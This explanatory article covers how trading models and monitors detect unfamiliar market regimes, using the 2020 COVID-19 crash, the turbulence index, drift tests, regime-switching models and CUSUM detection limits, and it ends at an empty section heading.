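# Recognising unprecedented market regimes: distribution shift and model confidence in trading systems

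## Learned trading models and the market crash of 2020

A learned trading model is a statistical model that derives its rules from past market data and whose outputs determine what an investor buys and sells. It works as long as the patterns in that data persist, which they may not. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. Such shifts are common in markets, as when interest rates change direction or one industry comes to dominate an index, and most do limited damage. A few produce a regime (a period with its own typical returns, volatility and correlations) that has few or no examples in the model's training data. In February and March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, US shares lost a third of their value in under five weeks. That crash is a good test case, partly because exchanges and regulators documented it to the second.

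### From market data to a position

In a simple example with invented numbers, a model receives a row of figures every evening for each of 100 shares. For one share, the row shows a return of 6% over the past month, typical daily price swings of 2%, and a few facts about the company, such as its profit relative to its share price. The model might output a forecast that this share will beat the market by 1% over the next 20 trading days. It might instead output a ranking that places the share third out of 100, without estimating how much it will outperform. Or it might directly output an action, such as buying 200 of the company's shares.

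A further rule turns the output into a position. With a ranking, a common rule is to buy the top ten shares and short the bottom ten, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The amount put into each share often depends on its volatility, so a share with daily swings of 4% gets half as much money as one with swings of 2%. None of these steps checks whether tonight's figures resemble the model's training data, so the model still produces a ranking in a panic, just as it does on a quiet day.

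*When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) describes a ranker of this kind, and its results provide numerical examples of the field's terms. The ranker uses boosted decision trees (many small trees of yes-or-no splits, each correcting the errors of the trees before it) to order up to 100 US shares with exposure to artificial intelligence by their expected returns over 20, 60 or 90 trading days. The paper is a single-author preprint and its trades are simulated on past data, so its figures are useful as illustrations but are weak evidence of what such a model would earn with real money.

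A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of conditions in the data it learned from. In *The Unprecedented Stock Market Reaction to COVID-19*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2020) counted 1,143 days since 1900 on which the US market rose or fell by more than 2.5%, or 3.5% of all trading days. At that rate, a training set of 1,000 days would contain about 35 such days. Between 24 February and 24 March 2020, there were 18 in 22 trading days.

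Developers usually judge a model by a walk-forward test, a backtest that repeatedly trains the model on past data and tests it on the period that follows. Sanderink's test has 109 such rounds between February 2016 and February 2025. This procedure keeps future prices out of the model, but hindsight can still influence the developer's other choices. Sanderink's ranker picks from a fixed list of AI shares, and if somebody drew up that list knowing which companies later mattered, the results of every round look better than they should.

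Sanderink's simulated portfolio returned 87.0% a year on average, with a volatility of 31.8%. Its reported Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns, usually per year, was 2.73. Many fund managers would be content with a ratio of 1, which is another reason to treat 2.73 as a backtest result. The portfolio's worst drawdown, or fall in value from its last peak, was 18.1%.

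RankIC measures the ranking itself, as the rank correlation on one date between the model's scores and the returns that followed. A perfect order scores 1, a useless one 0, and an exactly reversed one −1. Even good values are small, because a slight edge adds up over many shares and dates. Sanderink's 20-day ranking averaged 0.072 from 2016 to 2023 and 0.010 from 2024 on, when a rally in AI shares reshuffled the market. The 60-day and 90-day rankings turned slightly negative. The simulated portfolio still made money after 2024, but it holds only the shares at the two ends of the ranking, and it gained 64% in a single month. A 20-day RankIC can be calculated only 20 trading days after the ranking, when the returns are known.

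The VIX is an index of the volatility that option prices imply for US shares over the next 30 days, stated as a yearly percentage. Dividing it by 16 gives a rough daily figure, so a VIX of 16 corresponds to typical moves of about 1% a day. Traders often treat the index as a general warning sign.

An alarm for model failure can be scored by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random bad day above a random good one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Sanderink used the VIX to separate the days on which the ranker failed from those on which it worked, the AUROC was 0.449, slightly worse than guessing. An alarm based on the ranker's own recent results reached 0.72. Market fear and model failure do not always coincide; in 2024, for example, the ranker lost most of its skill during a rally.

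### The crash by date

Investors took little notice of the virus at first. The Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, but the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, still closed at a record 3,386 on 19 February (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *29 Days Later*, 2020). Over the next 23 trading days it fell 34% (Fortune, 2020), closing at 2,237.40 on 23 March.

The table gives the main dates. The daily moves and the times of the trading halts come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the US exchanges. The VIX levels come from Macroption's *VIX All Time High* and the *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Most of the events also come from the Board's review.

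| Date (2020) | S&P 500 | VIX | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | record close, 3,386 | | |
| 24 February | −3.4% | 25 | First trading day after Italy's first local lockdowns |
| 27 February | −4.4% | 39 | |
| 3 March | −2.8% | | Federal Reserve cuts its rate by half a point |
| 9 March | −7.6% | | First halt, 9:34 a.m.; oil drops by about 30% |
| 12 March | −9.5% | 75 | Second halt, 9:35 a.m., a day after the WHO declares a pandemic |
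| 13 March | +9.3% | 58 | |
| 16 March | −12% | 83 | Third halt, one second after the open |
| 17 March | +6% | | Federal Reserve backs short-term company debt |
| 18 March | −5.2% | | Fourth halt, 12:56 p.m.; European Central Bank announces €750 billion of purchases |
| 20 March | −4.3% | 66 | |
| 23 March | low, 2,237 | | Federal Reserve promises purchases without a fixed limit |

For scale, the average daily move in the first three weeks of February had been 0.7%.

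The market-wide circuit breaker halted US share trading four times in March 2020. It stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close, stops it again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends the trading day at 20%. Before that month it had tripped only once, in 1997, since it was introduced after the 1987 crash, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mad March* (2020). Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the open. On 16 March selling was so heavy that most S&P 500 shares had not completed their opening auction when trading stopped, so a model that used official opening prices as an input had very few of them.

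The Financial Stability Board divides the slide into two phases, and the change between them matters as much for a trading model as the size of the losses. Until about 9 March, investors sold shares and bought government bonds, as they usually do under stress, and the yield on the ten-year US Treasury bond fell from around 1.5% at the start of February to 0.57%. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so Treasuries cushioned the portfolios that held them, as they had in the past.

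From 11 to 23 March that relationship failed, and shares and government bonds fell together. Companies, households and funds sold whatever they could, including Treasuries, to raise cash. Withdrawals from funds and demands for more collateral may have forced some of the selling. Prices that normally move together diverged, including those of Treasury bonds and their futures contracts. The volume of orders ready to trade in ten-year Treasuries dropped 93% from its February average, according to International Monetary Fund figures that the Board cites.

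The crash involved two kinds of distribution shift. The leap in volatility was a covariate shift, a change in a model's inputs while the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A concept shift is a change in the link itself. A model that had learned to expect bonds to rise when shares fall faced a concept shift in mid-March, and the same reversal could have occurred with ordinary inputs.

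### Rescue and rebound

Central banks acted early, but with little immediate effect. On Sunday 15 March the Federal Reserve cut its rate by a full point, to nearly zero, and announced purchases of $500 billion in Treasuries and $200 billion in mortgage bonds. The 12% fall came the next day. Broader measures followed. The Board counts 14 measures by major central banks in three weeks. On 23 March the Federal Reserve promised to buy Treasuries and mortgage bonds in whatever amounts the market needed, and set up two facilities to support company borrowing. US shares reached their low that day. The Board considers it highly likely that the stress would have become much worse without intervention. Nobody can test that directly, but the timing of the market low is consistent with it.

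The market rebounded nearly as sharply as it had fallen. Fortune reported that the index rose 17.6% in the next three sessions. Baker and colleagues found that it had gained 30% by the end of April, though volatility was still well above its level before the pandemic. By 26 June the gain was 35%, according to the *DERA Economic and Risk Outlook* (2020) from the SEC, the US market regulator. The index needed a 51% rise to recover its 34% loss, and it passed its February high on 18 August, according to the Oman Observer's *US stocks in 2020*. A similar recovery after the 1987 crash took 20 months, according to a strategist cited in Fox Business' *COVID-19 panic stock selling burned investors with shortest bear market ever*.

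### What had happened before, and what had not

The S&P 500 had fallen as far before 2020, and volatility had been about as high. Reuters' *Say goodbye to the shortest bear market in S&P 500 history* reports that the index lost 57% of its value in the bear market of the 2008 financial crisis, and that it loses 37% in the average bear market. The VIX closed at a record 82.69 on 16 March 2020. Bloomberg's *Stock Market Volatility Tops Financial Crisis With VIX at Record* gives the earlier record close as 80.86, in November 2008, and the highest level within a day as 89.53, in October 2008, which 2020 did not reach. The VIX did not yet exist in 1987, but the exchange behind it has estimated that it would have risen into the 140s that year, as Schaeffer's Investment Research's *What a Historically High VIX Means for Stocks* (2020) reports. A model whose data went back to 2008 therefore had examples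 of volatility this high, but a model trained only on the years since 2010 did not.

The market also fell much faster in 2020 than in the slide of 2007 to 2009, which took about seventeen months. *The VIX's Wild Ride*, from the US securities industry trade body SIFMA, shows the VIX passing through the 20s and 30s before it broke above that range in October 2008; in 2020 it went from normal levels in January to its record in mid-March. According to *March Market Madness Unprecedented*, the S&P 500 took only 16 sessions to fall 20% from its peak. *Tracking Stocks Behavior During a Bear Market* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2020) puts the typical figure at about 175. The closest comparisons are 1929 and 1987, and few trading models have either year in their data. The 18 jumps in 22 trading days are the most in any period of that length since 1900. They went in both directions, which hurts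 any strategy that reacts to the previous day's move.

The cause of the crash had no precedent in market data. Baker and colleagues read the next-day newspaper explanation for each of the more than 1,100 jumps before 24 February 2020 and found none that blamed an infectious disease. From then to the end of April, newspapers attributed 23 or 24 of 27 jumps to the pandemic or the response to it. Journalists' explanations are weak evidence, but the contrast is too large to be a product of how journalists explain jumps. Training a model on a longer history would not have helped and might have made it worse. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 left only mild traces on US share prices, so a model trained on data covering all three would have learned that pandemics hardly affect share prices. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to business closures and social distancing,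 which hurt a service economy much more than they would have hurt the economy of 1918.

The policy response was partly new. The Federal Reserve revived several facilities from 2008, so a model could in principle have learned the effect of a rescue from that year's data. But its facilities for company bonds were new, some other central banks bought riskier securities for the first time, and the Financial Stability Board calls the central banks' actions as a whole unprecedented.

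### Three questions

Some departures from the training distribution may be easier than others for a learned trading model, or a monitor attached to it, to detect. In March 2020 the change was obvious from the inputs, which included a VIX of 83, and noticing it required no elaborate detector. The 2024 rally that broke Sanderink's ranker produced no such clear signal.

A trading model may not recognise a new market regime in time. An investor who ranked shares at the close on 19 February for the following 20 trading days could not score that ranking until 18 March, the day of the fourth trading halt and three sessions before the market's low.

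Acting on the warning does not necessarily help. An investor who sold everything at the close on 19 March, with the S&P 500 at 2,409, would have avoided a further loss of 7%. If still waiting for calm on 30 April, the same investor would have missed a gain of about 21% from the sale price.

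## Measuring how unfamiliar current market data are

A monitor can compare a model's inputs with its training data on the evening the inputs arrive, without waiting for the returns needed to calculate a RankIC. Several statistical methods each reduce this comparison to a number and raise an alarm when the number passes a threshold. They measure different kinds of unfamiliarity, so a day can score as extreme on one and ordinary on another.

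### The turbulence index

The best-known measure of this kind in finance is the turbulence index, which Kritzman and Li named in 2010. The formula is much older. According to Portfolio Optimizer's *The Turbulence Index*, the statistician Mahalanobis introduced it in the 1920s to classify human skulls. For one day's returns, the index is

d = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

Here y is the list of the day's returns, and μ is the list of average returns over a reference period. Σ is the covariance matrix for that period, a table of how much each asset usually moves and which assets usually move together. Large returns and unusual combinations of returns both raise d.

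Suppose shares have a daily volatility of 1% and bonds 0.4%, their correlation is −0.4, and both have average returns of zero. With two assets, the formula becomes d = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation and a and b are the two returns divided by their volatilities. If shares fall 2% and bonds rise 0.8%, then a is −2, b is +2, and d is (4 − 3.2 + 4) / 0.84, or 5.7. If bonds fall 0.8% instead, the middle term changes sign and d is 13.3.

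If returns follow a normal distribution, d exceeds 9.2 on 1% of days, reaches at least 5.7 about one day in 17, and reaches at least 13.3 about one day in 800. A monitor with a threshold of 9.2 raises an alarm only when the two assets fall together, although each moves by the same amount in both cases. The joint fall resembles the second phase of the 2020 slide, when Treasuries stopped offsetting losses on shares. On the worst days, however, the fall in shares was large enough to raise an alarm by itself. A 12% fall in shares, with bonds unchanged, gives a d of 171.

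Real returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution, so the index exceeds a threshold of 9.2 on more than one day in a hundred. Many users therefore compare the index with its own history. Estimating the covariance matrix is a bigger problem. For 100 shares the matrix has 5,050 distinct entries. A year of daily data is far too little to estimate them well, and inverting the matrix magnifies the errors.

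The result also depends on the reference period. Kritzman and Li calculated averages and covariances from their full sample, January 1980 to April 2009, so their reading for the 1987 crash depends partly on data from 2008. Portfolio Optimizer avoided this hindsight by using only the data available at each date. Its weekly index for seven asset classes still jumped during the European debt crisis, the pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and tended to stay high for a couple of weeks. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a labelled chart from a company that sells the calculation, and the company gives no alarm threshold or count of false alarms.

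With a moving reference period, the volatilities in Σ rise once crisis days enter the window. If both volatilities quadruple and the correlation stays the same, the day that scored 13.3 now scores 0.8. The index can therefore return to normal while the market is still far from anything in a model's training data. A moving window suits a gauge of market stress, but a monitor for one model needs a reference fixed to that model's training data.

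The index also gives its lowest possible score, zero, to a day on which every return equals its average. One such day means little, but a month of them would be very strange, and the index would still be zero on each day.

### Density and reconstruction error

A density detector estimates how common each combination of inputs was in the training data and raises an alarm when today's combination falls in a region with little or no data. The turbulence index is the simplest case and uses a single normal distribution. A more flexible estimate could use separate clusters for calm and stressed markets. A day halfway between the two would then count as unusual even though it lies near the overall average.

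Flexible estimates need a lot of data, and the amount grows quickly with the number of inputs. Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022), in *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, note that classical density methods scale poorly to data with many dimensions and that generative neural networks can be overconfident on complex inputs. They instead measure the Mahalanobis distance on the shorter list of numbers into which the monitored model converts each input, and combine it with a similarity score. The combined score separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.74 for speech and 0.77 for brain recordings, neither of which is market data. A trading model might also discard the feature that distinguishes a new regime if that feature never helped it predict returns in the past.

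An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. After training on past market data, it should rebuild familiar days well and unfamiliar days badly, so a large error serves as a warning.

The two-asset example shows how this can fail. A linear autoencoder, the simplest type, has to summarise the day in one number. Because shares and bonds usually move in opposite directions, it learns to keep the difference between them (in units of volatility) and drop what they have in common. It rebuilds the day with shares down 2% and bonds up 0.8% perfectly. It rebuilds the day with both down as two zeros, a large error that correctly triggers the alarm. But if shares fall 12% and bonds rise 4.8%, the autoencoder makes no error, because the move follows the usual pattern at six times the size, even though the turbulence index for that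 day is 206. Autoencoders in practice are non-linear and often rebuild data badly outside the range of their training data, but this isn't guaranteed.

In *Trading Confidence*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a reconstruction-error score to a software agent that trades US share indices. They weighted the error on each input by that input's influence on a price forecast, so an unusual value in an unimportant input adds little to the score. In tests on five indices over four recessions, including the 2020 recession, an agent with this score and two other measures of uncertainty returned 21.67% on average, against 3.23% for a standard agent of the same type. Because the agent used all three measures together, the comparison does not show how much the reconstruction error contributed. The higher return also does not establish that the error rose at the right time.

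### Comparing whole samples

Two-sample tests compare a batch of recent data with a batch of training data, so they can detect a month of unusually calm trading that the turbulence index misses.

Suppose a model uses each share's volatility over the past 20 days as an input. A developer sorts the training values into five bins, each holding 20% of them. From lowest to highest volatility, the same bins hold 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50% of recent values, so high volatility has become more common. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative proportions of the two datasets. The first three bins hold 60% of the training values but only 30% of the recent ones, so the statistic is 0.30. The population stability index (PSI) is the sum, across all bins, of the difference between the two proportions multiplied by the logarithm of their ratio, which is 0.57 here.

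With 60 independent recent values and a very large training set, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of about 0.18 would be significant at the usual 5% level. But successive readings of 20-day volatility share 19 of their 20 returns, so 60 days of readings for one stock contain only about three separate measurements. The standard test, which assumes independent values, therefore greatly overstates the evidence. PSI thresholds are set by convention and don't measure statistical significance.

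*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), a sequel to *When Alpha Breaks* about monitoring the same kind of ranker, sets a population stability index (PSI) of 0.20 as the trigger for a retraining review and 0.50 as critical. On 13 March 2026, the PSI was 1.93 for 20-day volatility and 1.85 for average trading volume. A broad tariff announcement hit the market on 2 April. The PSI could not have predicted the announcement, but the inputs had already moved far from the training data. By 13 April the highest reading was 0.645. Sanderink had by then replaced the model with retrained versions, each with a new reference sample, so the drop does not mean that conditions had become more familiar. The paper treats the episode as an illustration, and a single episode is too little evidence for a much stronger claim.

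Both tests check one input at a time, so they can miss a change in how inputs move together. Suppose that in the training data, shares rise and bonds fall by one standard deviation each on half the days, and the reverse happens on the other half. In the recent data, both rise on half the days and both fall on the other half, by the same amounts as before. Each asset's own distribution is unchanged, so both statistics are zero.

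Maximum mean discrepancy compares the joint distributions. It scores the similarity of every pair of days, from 1 for identical days down towards 0 for very different ones, and measures how much more days resemble others in their own sample than those in the other sample. With a standard similarity function, a Gaussian kernel with a width of one volatility, the average score is 0.51 within each sample and 0.135 across the two. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.51 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.135 = 0.75, compared with zero for identical samples. The result depends on the kernel's width, since pairs of days all score close to 0 if it is far too small and close to 1 if it is far too large.

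All of these tests need a window of recent data. Bhaskhar and colleagues ran a similar test on sequences of their distance scores, using windows of 25 or 50 inputs, and observed that smaller windows detected changes sooner. With daily data, a 50-input window would cover more than twice the length of the 2020 market slide.

None of these comparisons includes outcomes. When Sanderink used feature drift to identify the days on which the ranker failed, the AUROC was 0.517, close to guessing. Sanderink also proves that no score computed from inputs alone can do better than chance when the input distribution has not changed. A combined drift score did have some value as an early warning, predicting with an AUROC of 0.637 whether the ranker's recent record would be poor ten trading days later.

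### Models that sort days into regimes

A hidden Markov model assumes that the market is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state has its own average return and volatility, and the market moves between states with fixed probabilities. Nobody observes the state directly, so the model estimates it from returns. *Bull and Bear Markets During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Maheu, McCurdy and Song, 2020) fits a four-state model to weekly US share returns from 1885 to November 2020.

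| State | Average weekly return | Weekly volatility | Long-run share of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | −0.94% | 5.60% | 8% |
| Bear rally | +0.23% | 2.44% | 25% |
| Bull correction | −0.11% | 1.85% | 36% |
| Bull | +0.52% | 1.09% | 32% |

Their estimates allow the calculation to be done by hand. Suppose the market is certainly in a bull correction this week. Before next week's return arrives, the model gives a 1.3% chance of a move to the bear state, a 9.7% chance of a return to the bull state, and about an 89% chance of no change. The index then falls 4%, which is 2.6 times as likely in the bear state as in a bull correction. The model multiplies each state's probability by the likelihood of the return in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The probability of the bear state rises to only 4%. The following week the index falls 8%, which is about 1,300 times as likely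 in the bear state, and the bear probability jumps to 98%.

Because the state probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%, they cannot show that no state fits. If the index fell 20% in a week, the return would fit even the bear state poorly, at more than three times that state's volatility from its average. It would fit the other three states far worse, so the model would still assign the bear state a probability of almost 100%. The model therefore assigns a new regime to the nearest old one, and the probability it assigns can be highest when the fit is worst. The total before rescaling measures how likely the return was under the whole model and falls sharply when no state fits, so a monitor can track it alongside the state probabilities.

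The models had a less extreme version of this problem in the summer of 2020, when share prices were rising but volatility was still high. A two-state model classified those months as a bull market, whereas the four-state model had a closer match and classified them as a bear rally. This difference affected returns in a simulation by Maheu and colleagues. An investor who held shares only while the combined probability of the four-state model's two bull states was above 50% lost 0.9% a year in 2020, while simply holding the index gained 13.1%. A rule that also bought in bear rallies earned 22%. Both rules relied on forecasts that used only past data, but one unusual year is a weak test, and nothing in the paper indicates that they chose the better rule in advance.

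Published regime charts often make these models look quicker than they are because they plot smoothed probabilities, which use the whole data set, including returns from after the date shown. In the two-week example, the investor put the probability of the bear state at 4% after the 4% fall. Once the 8% fall is in the data, the smoothed probability for that earlier week becomes 72%. A chart drawn later would therefore show a warning a week before the 8% fall that no investor could have had at the time.

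Maheu and colleagues also ran the model in real time, re-estimating it each week on past data to forecast the week ahead. The forecasts mostly agreed with the smoothed estimates, except from July to September 2020. In those months the forecasts gave some weight to a new bull market, while the smoothed estimates put the whole period firmly in the bear regime.

A jump model does a similar job without probabilities. Each state has a centre, a typical set of values for features such as recent return and volatility. The model assigns every day to a state so as to minimise the total squared distance between days and their centres, plus a fixed penalty for each change of state. The penalty stops the model from changing state every time the market has one bad day. The fitting algorithm alternates between finding the best sequence of states for the current centres and moving each centre to the average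 of its days.

Suppose the penalty is 10 and each new day fits the "stress" centre better than the "calm" centre by 3. After three days a switch would save 9, less than the penalty, so all three keep the calm label. On the fourth day the saving reaches 12, and the model switches and relabels the previous three days as stress. A finished chart therefore again dates the change earlier than anyone could have known about it. Like the hidden Markov model, this model has a fixed set of states and assigns a new regime to the closest existing state.

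Research since 2025 has added more flexible tools. Sanderink surveys deep generative models of regimes, classifiers that search for similar past periods, and several change-point methods, which look for the date of a break instead of naming a state. Sanderink criticises these methods for describing the market without testing whether any particular trading model still works. An experiment in the same paper gives this criticism limited support. Adding the output of a three-state hidden Markov model to a second model, which predicts the ranker's errors, changed the accuracy of its 20-day predictions by less than 0.001. However, the second model already used market volatility and the VIX as inputs, so the states probably added little new information.

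### Alarm dates in February and March 2020

The table compares four simple alarms with the S&P 500's distance from its record close on 19 February. The first is the turbulence index for shares alone, with the 1% volatility from the example, so its 99% threshold is a daily move of about 2.6%.

| Alarm | First crossing | S&P 500 below its record |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulence index for shares, above the 99% threshold | 24 February | 5% |
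| Four-state model, bear state | 26 February | 8% |
| VIX closes above 30 | 27 February | 12% |
| VIX closes above its 2008 record | 16 March | 30% |

The four-state model's date comes from smoothed probabilities, but hindsight probably made little difference here. The model uses Wednesday prices, and the market peaked on Wednesday 19 February, so the model could not have reacted before 26 February. By then the index had fallen 8% in a week. With the published estimates, a fall of that size immediately lifts the bear probability above 90%, whether the market starts in the bull state or in a bull correction. The paper also describes large falls from the week of 29 January as early evidence of a change, but this is less convincing because the index set a record three weeks later.

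The first three alarms came when most of the 34% fall was still ahead. But they signalled only that market conditions were unusual, which happens fairly often. At the long-run rate that Baker and colleagues found, moves of this size occur about nine times a year on average. The reading on 24 February gave no indication that a historic crash was starting. An alarm triggered only by an unprecedented level avoids nearly all of these false alarms, but in 2020 the VIX did not reach such a level until 16 March, five trading days before the low.

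### Inputs that hide or exaggerate a shift

The standard way of preparing data for a stock ranker can remove the information a detector needs to recognise an unfamiliar market. Many rankers, including Sanderink's, replace each input with its rank among all shares on the same date. If three shares return +1%, 0% and −1% on a quiet day, and −9%, −10% and −11% in a crash, their ranks are the same on both days. A turbulence index, an autoencoder or a two-sample test that used only the ranks would give both days the same score. Ranking also removes the information in a market-wide figure such as the VIX, because the figure is the same for every share.

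Real crashes also change the order of shares, as when airlines fall further than supermarkets, but a test that examines one input at a time cannot detect this. Ranks always run evenly from first to last, so each input's distribution is the same every day. Only the relationships between inputs can change, for example if last year's winners become this week's biggest losers. Ranks could hardly produce PSI readings near 2, so Sanderink's monitor presumably used the values before ranking.

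Ranking may also explain one of the paper's negative results. Sanderink gave the error-predicting model two measures of novelty, the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest training examples, but neither improved it. Sanderink attributes this to the use of a fixed group of similar shares, which rarely produces inputs unlike those in a growing training set. If the novelty measures used ranked inputs, the ranking alone could have made unfamiliar inputs rare.

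The VIX briefly overstated market stress on 5 August 2024. Japanese shares fell 12% that day, and the VIX reached 65.73 before the US market opened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Volatility Pros Say Record VIX Surge on Monday Was a Head Fake* (2024). It had previously been that high only in the crises of 2008 and 2020, but it finished the day at around 39.

*Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (Todorov and Vilkov, 2024), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, traces much of the jump to the way the index is built. The VIX formula uses the midpoint between the prices at which dealers offer to buy and sell an option, so the index can rise without any trades. In the bulletin's example, a dealer offers to buy an option at 5 cents and sell it at 15, a midpoint of 10. If both quotes rise by 5 cents, the midpoint is 15. If a nervous dealer raises the buying price to 10 but the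 selling price to 30, the midpoint is 20, and the VIX rises further.

The effect is strongest for put options that pay out only after a large fall in the market. They trade rarely, and the formula gives them extra weight because it divides each option's price by the square of its strike price (the index level below which the put pays out). On the morning of 5 August, the gap between buying and selling quotes for some of these puts exceeded 80% of the midpoint, compared with a typical 25%. Puts of this kind accounted for about 86% of the spike.

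Li and Askanazi (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Demystify the Surge in VIX*, an SEC working paper that rebuilt the index from the original quotes at 15-second intervals. The midpoint between the bid and ask for one put, which would pay out only if the S&P 500 fell below 3,500, rose from about $0.70 on 2 August to $50.25 at 8:37 a.m. on 5 August. They also found that the formula had taken in a wider range of remote options than usual, but that these options added at most 6 points to the index.

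Before the market opens, the index's operator, Cboe, delays publishing any drop of half a point or more for up to five minutes, to avoid publishing sudden errors, but it publishes rises at once. Li and Askanazi counted 262 such drops in their reconstruction of the morning of 5 August. At one moment, the quotes gave a value of 34.58 when the last published value was 48.34. A monitor that took in every published value would have received a series biased upward by this delay as well as by the inflated quotes.

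Cboe rejected the criticism of its index, according to the headline of Global Trading's *CBOE hits back at BIS VIX criticisms*, but its account of the day is close to the bulletin's. In a note quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Spike Isn't That Surprising in Panicked Market* (2024), Cboe's Xu called the episode "purely a liquidity event" and saw no economic reason for volatility to stay high. By contrast, she described the pandemic as both a liquidity event and an economic shock.

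Some of the alarm in August 2024 was justified, since a VIX of 39 is high. The index closed at the same level on 27 February 2020, before US shares lost a further quarter of their value. VIX futures, which investors can trade, unlike the index itself, would have helped to tell the two episodes apart. In 2020 they rose in step with the index, but on the morning of 5 August 2024 the index gained 42 points while the August futures gained about 5.

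## How soon a change can be detected

Sequential detection is the branch of statistics that deals with detecting a change while data are still arriving. A sequential monitor adds up small pieces of evidence from day to day until the total justifies an alarm. Statisticians have worked out how quickly any such monitor can detect a change if false alarms must stay rare. For trading models, the shortest possible delay ranges from a few days for a crash to several years for a signal that has quietly stopped working.

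### The cumulative sum

The best-known sequential monitor is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, devised by the statistician E. S. Page. It compares two descriptions of daily returns: the distribution f from before the change and the distribution g expected after it. Each day the monitor calculates how much more likely the return x is under g than under f, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total W:

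W today = max(0, W yesterday + ln[g(x) / f(x)])

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. Returns typical of the old regime lower W, and returns typical of the new one raise it. Without the floor at zero, W would become very negative over a few calm years, and a crash would have to reverse all of that before the alarm could go off.

Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise in daily volatility from 1% to 4% and assumes normally distributed returns with an average of zero. Each day then adds 0.469x² − 1.386 to W, where x is the day's return in percent. A day with no move lowers W by 1.4, a move of 1.7% leaves it about the same, and a move of 3.4% raises it by 4.0.

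With a threshold of 7.8, this monitor would have raised an alarm by 27 February 2020 at the latest. The S&P 500's 3.4% fall on 24 February would have raised the total to at least 4.0. Even if the index had not moved on the next two days, the total would still have been 1.3, and the 4.4% fall on 27 February would have added 7.7, taking it past the threshold. The alarm based on a VIX above 30 went off on the same day.

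Raising the detection threshold, h, makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that the average time between false alarms is at least e^h days. A developer who will accept an average of one false alarm every ten years, or 2,520 trading days, can therefore set h to ln(2,520), or about 7.8. According to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, the waiting times approximately follow an exponential distribution. If the average is ten years, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first year and a 37% chance of none in ten years.

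### The limit on speed

The statistician Gary Lorden derived the basic limit in 1971. If γ is the average time between false alarms, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. It equals the average of ln[g(x) / f(x)] when returns come from g, so it measures how much evidence a typical day adds after the change. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to language models, explains that the false-alarm budget requires ln(γ) nats of evidence and each observation supplies D nats.

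Lorden's delay is the worst case over all possible dates of the change and all possible data before it. He needed such a definition because, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, no single procedure has the shortest delay for every possible date. The CUSUM is the best possible rule by Lorden's measure, a result that *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) credits to Moustakides. No algorithm, however clever, can therefore beat the limit without more informative data.

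For a change in volatility from σ₀ to σ₁, D is ln(σ₀/σ₁) + σ₁²/(2σ₀²) − ½. For a change in the average return from μ₀ to μ₁ at constant volatility, D is (μ₁ − μ₀)²/(2σ²). The table applies these formulas to three changes, assuming one false alarm per ten years.

| Change in daily returns | D (nats per day) | Delay by the simple rule | Finer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility rises from 1% to 4% | 6.11 | about 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
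| Volatility rises from 1% to 1.5% | 0.22 | 36 days | about 23 days |
| Average return falls from +0.05% to −0.05%, volatility 1% | 0.005 | 1,570 days | about 370 days |

The simple rule is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. The last column uses more precise formulas from Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*. The correction is largest for the change in average return, where a threshold of 7.8 puts false alarms more than 2,000 years apart, much rarer than the developer intended. Lowering the threshold to about 2.7 gives one false alarm every ten years and cuts the delay from over six years to about a year and a half. For the crash, the correction lengthens the delay, because even a market with 4% volatility has quiet days that add little evidence.

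Either way, a crash can be detected within days, but a failed trading signal takes more than a year to detect. A strategy that earns 0.05% a day with 1% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, before subtracting the risk-free rate. If it starts losing 0.05% a day, it will lose about 18% in the 370 trading days before the alarm. Chance alone moves the result up or down by about 19% over the same period, so the loss is weak evidence that the signal has failed. If the average return falls to zero instead, the finer formulas give a delay of about 760 trading days, or three years.

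Accepting one false alarm a year instead of one a decade shortens the detection delay from 370 days to about 110 for the strategy that starts losing money. But if such strategies fail about once a decade, ten of every eleven alarms will then be false.

The rule also implies that the end of a crisis takes longer to detect than its start. When volatility falls from 4% back to 1%, D is only 0.92 and the simple rule gives a delay of 8.5 days, compared with about one day for the rise. An 8% move is nearly impossible in a calm market, so a single one is enough to show that volatility has risen. Quiet days are common in both regimes, so it takes several to show that volatility has fallen.

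### When returns break the assumptions

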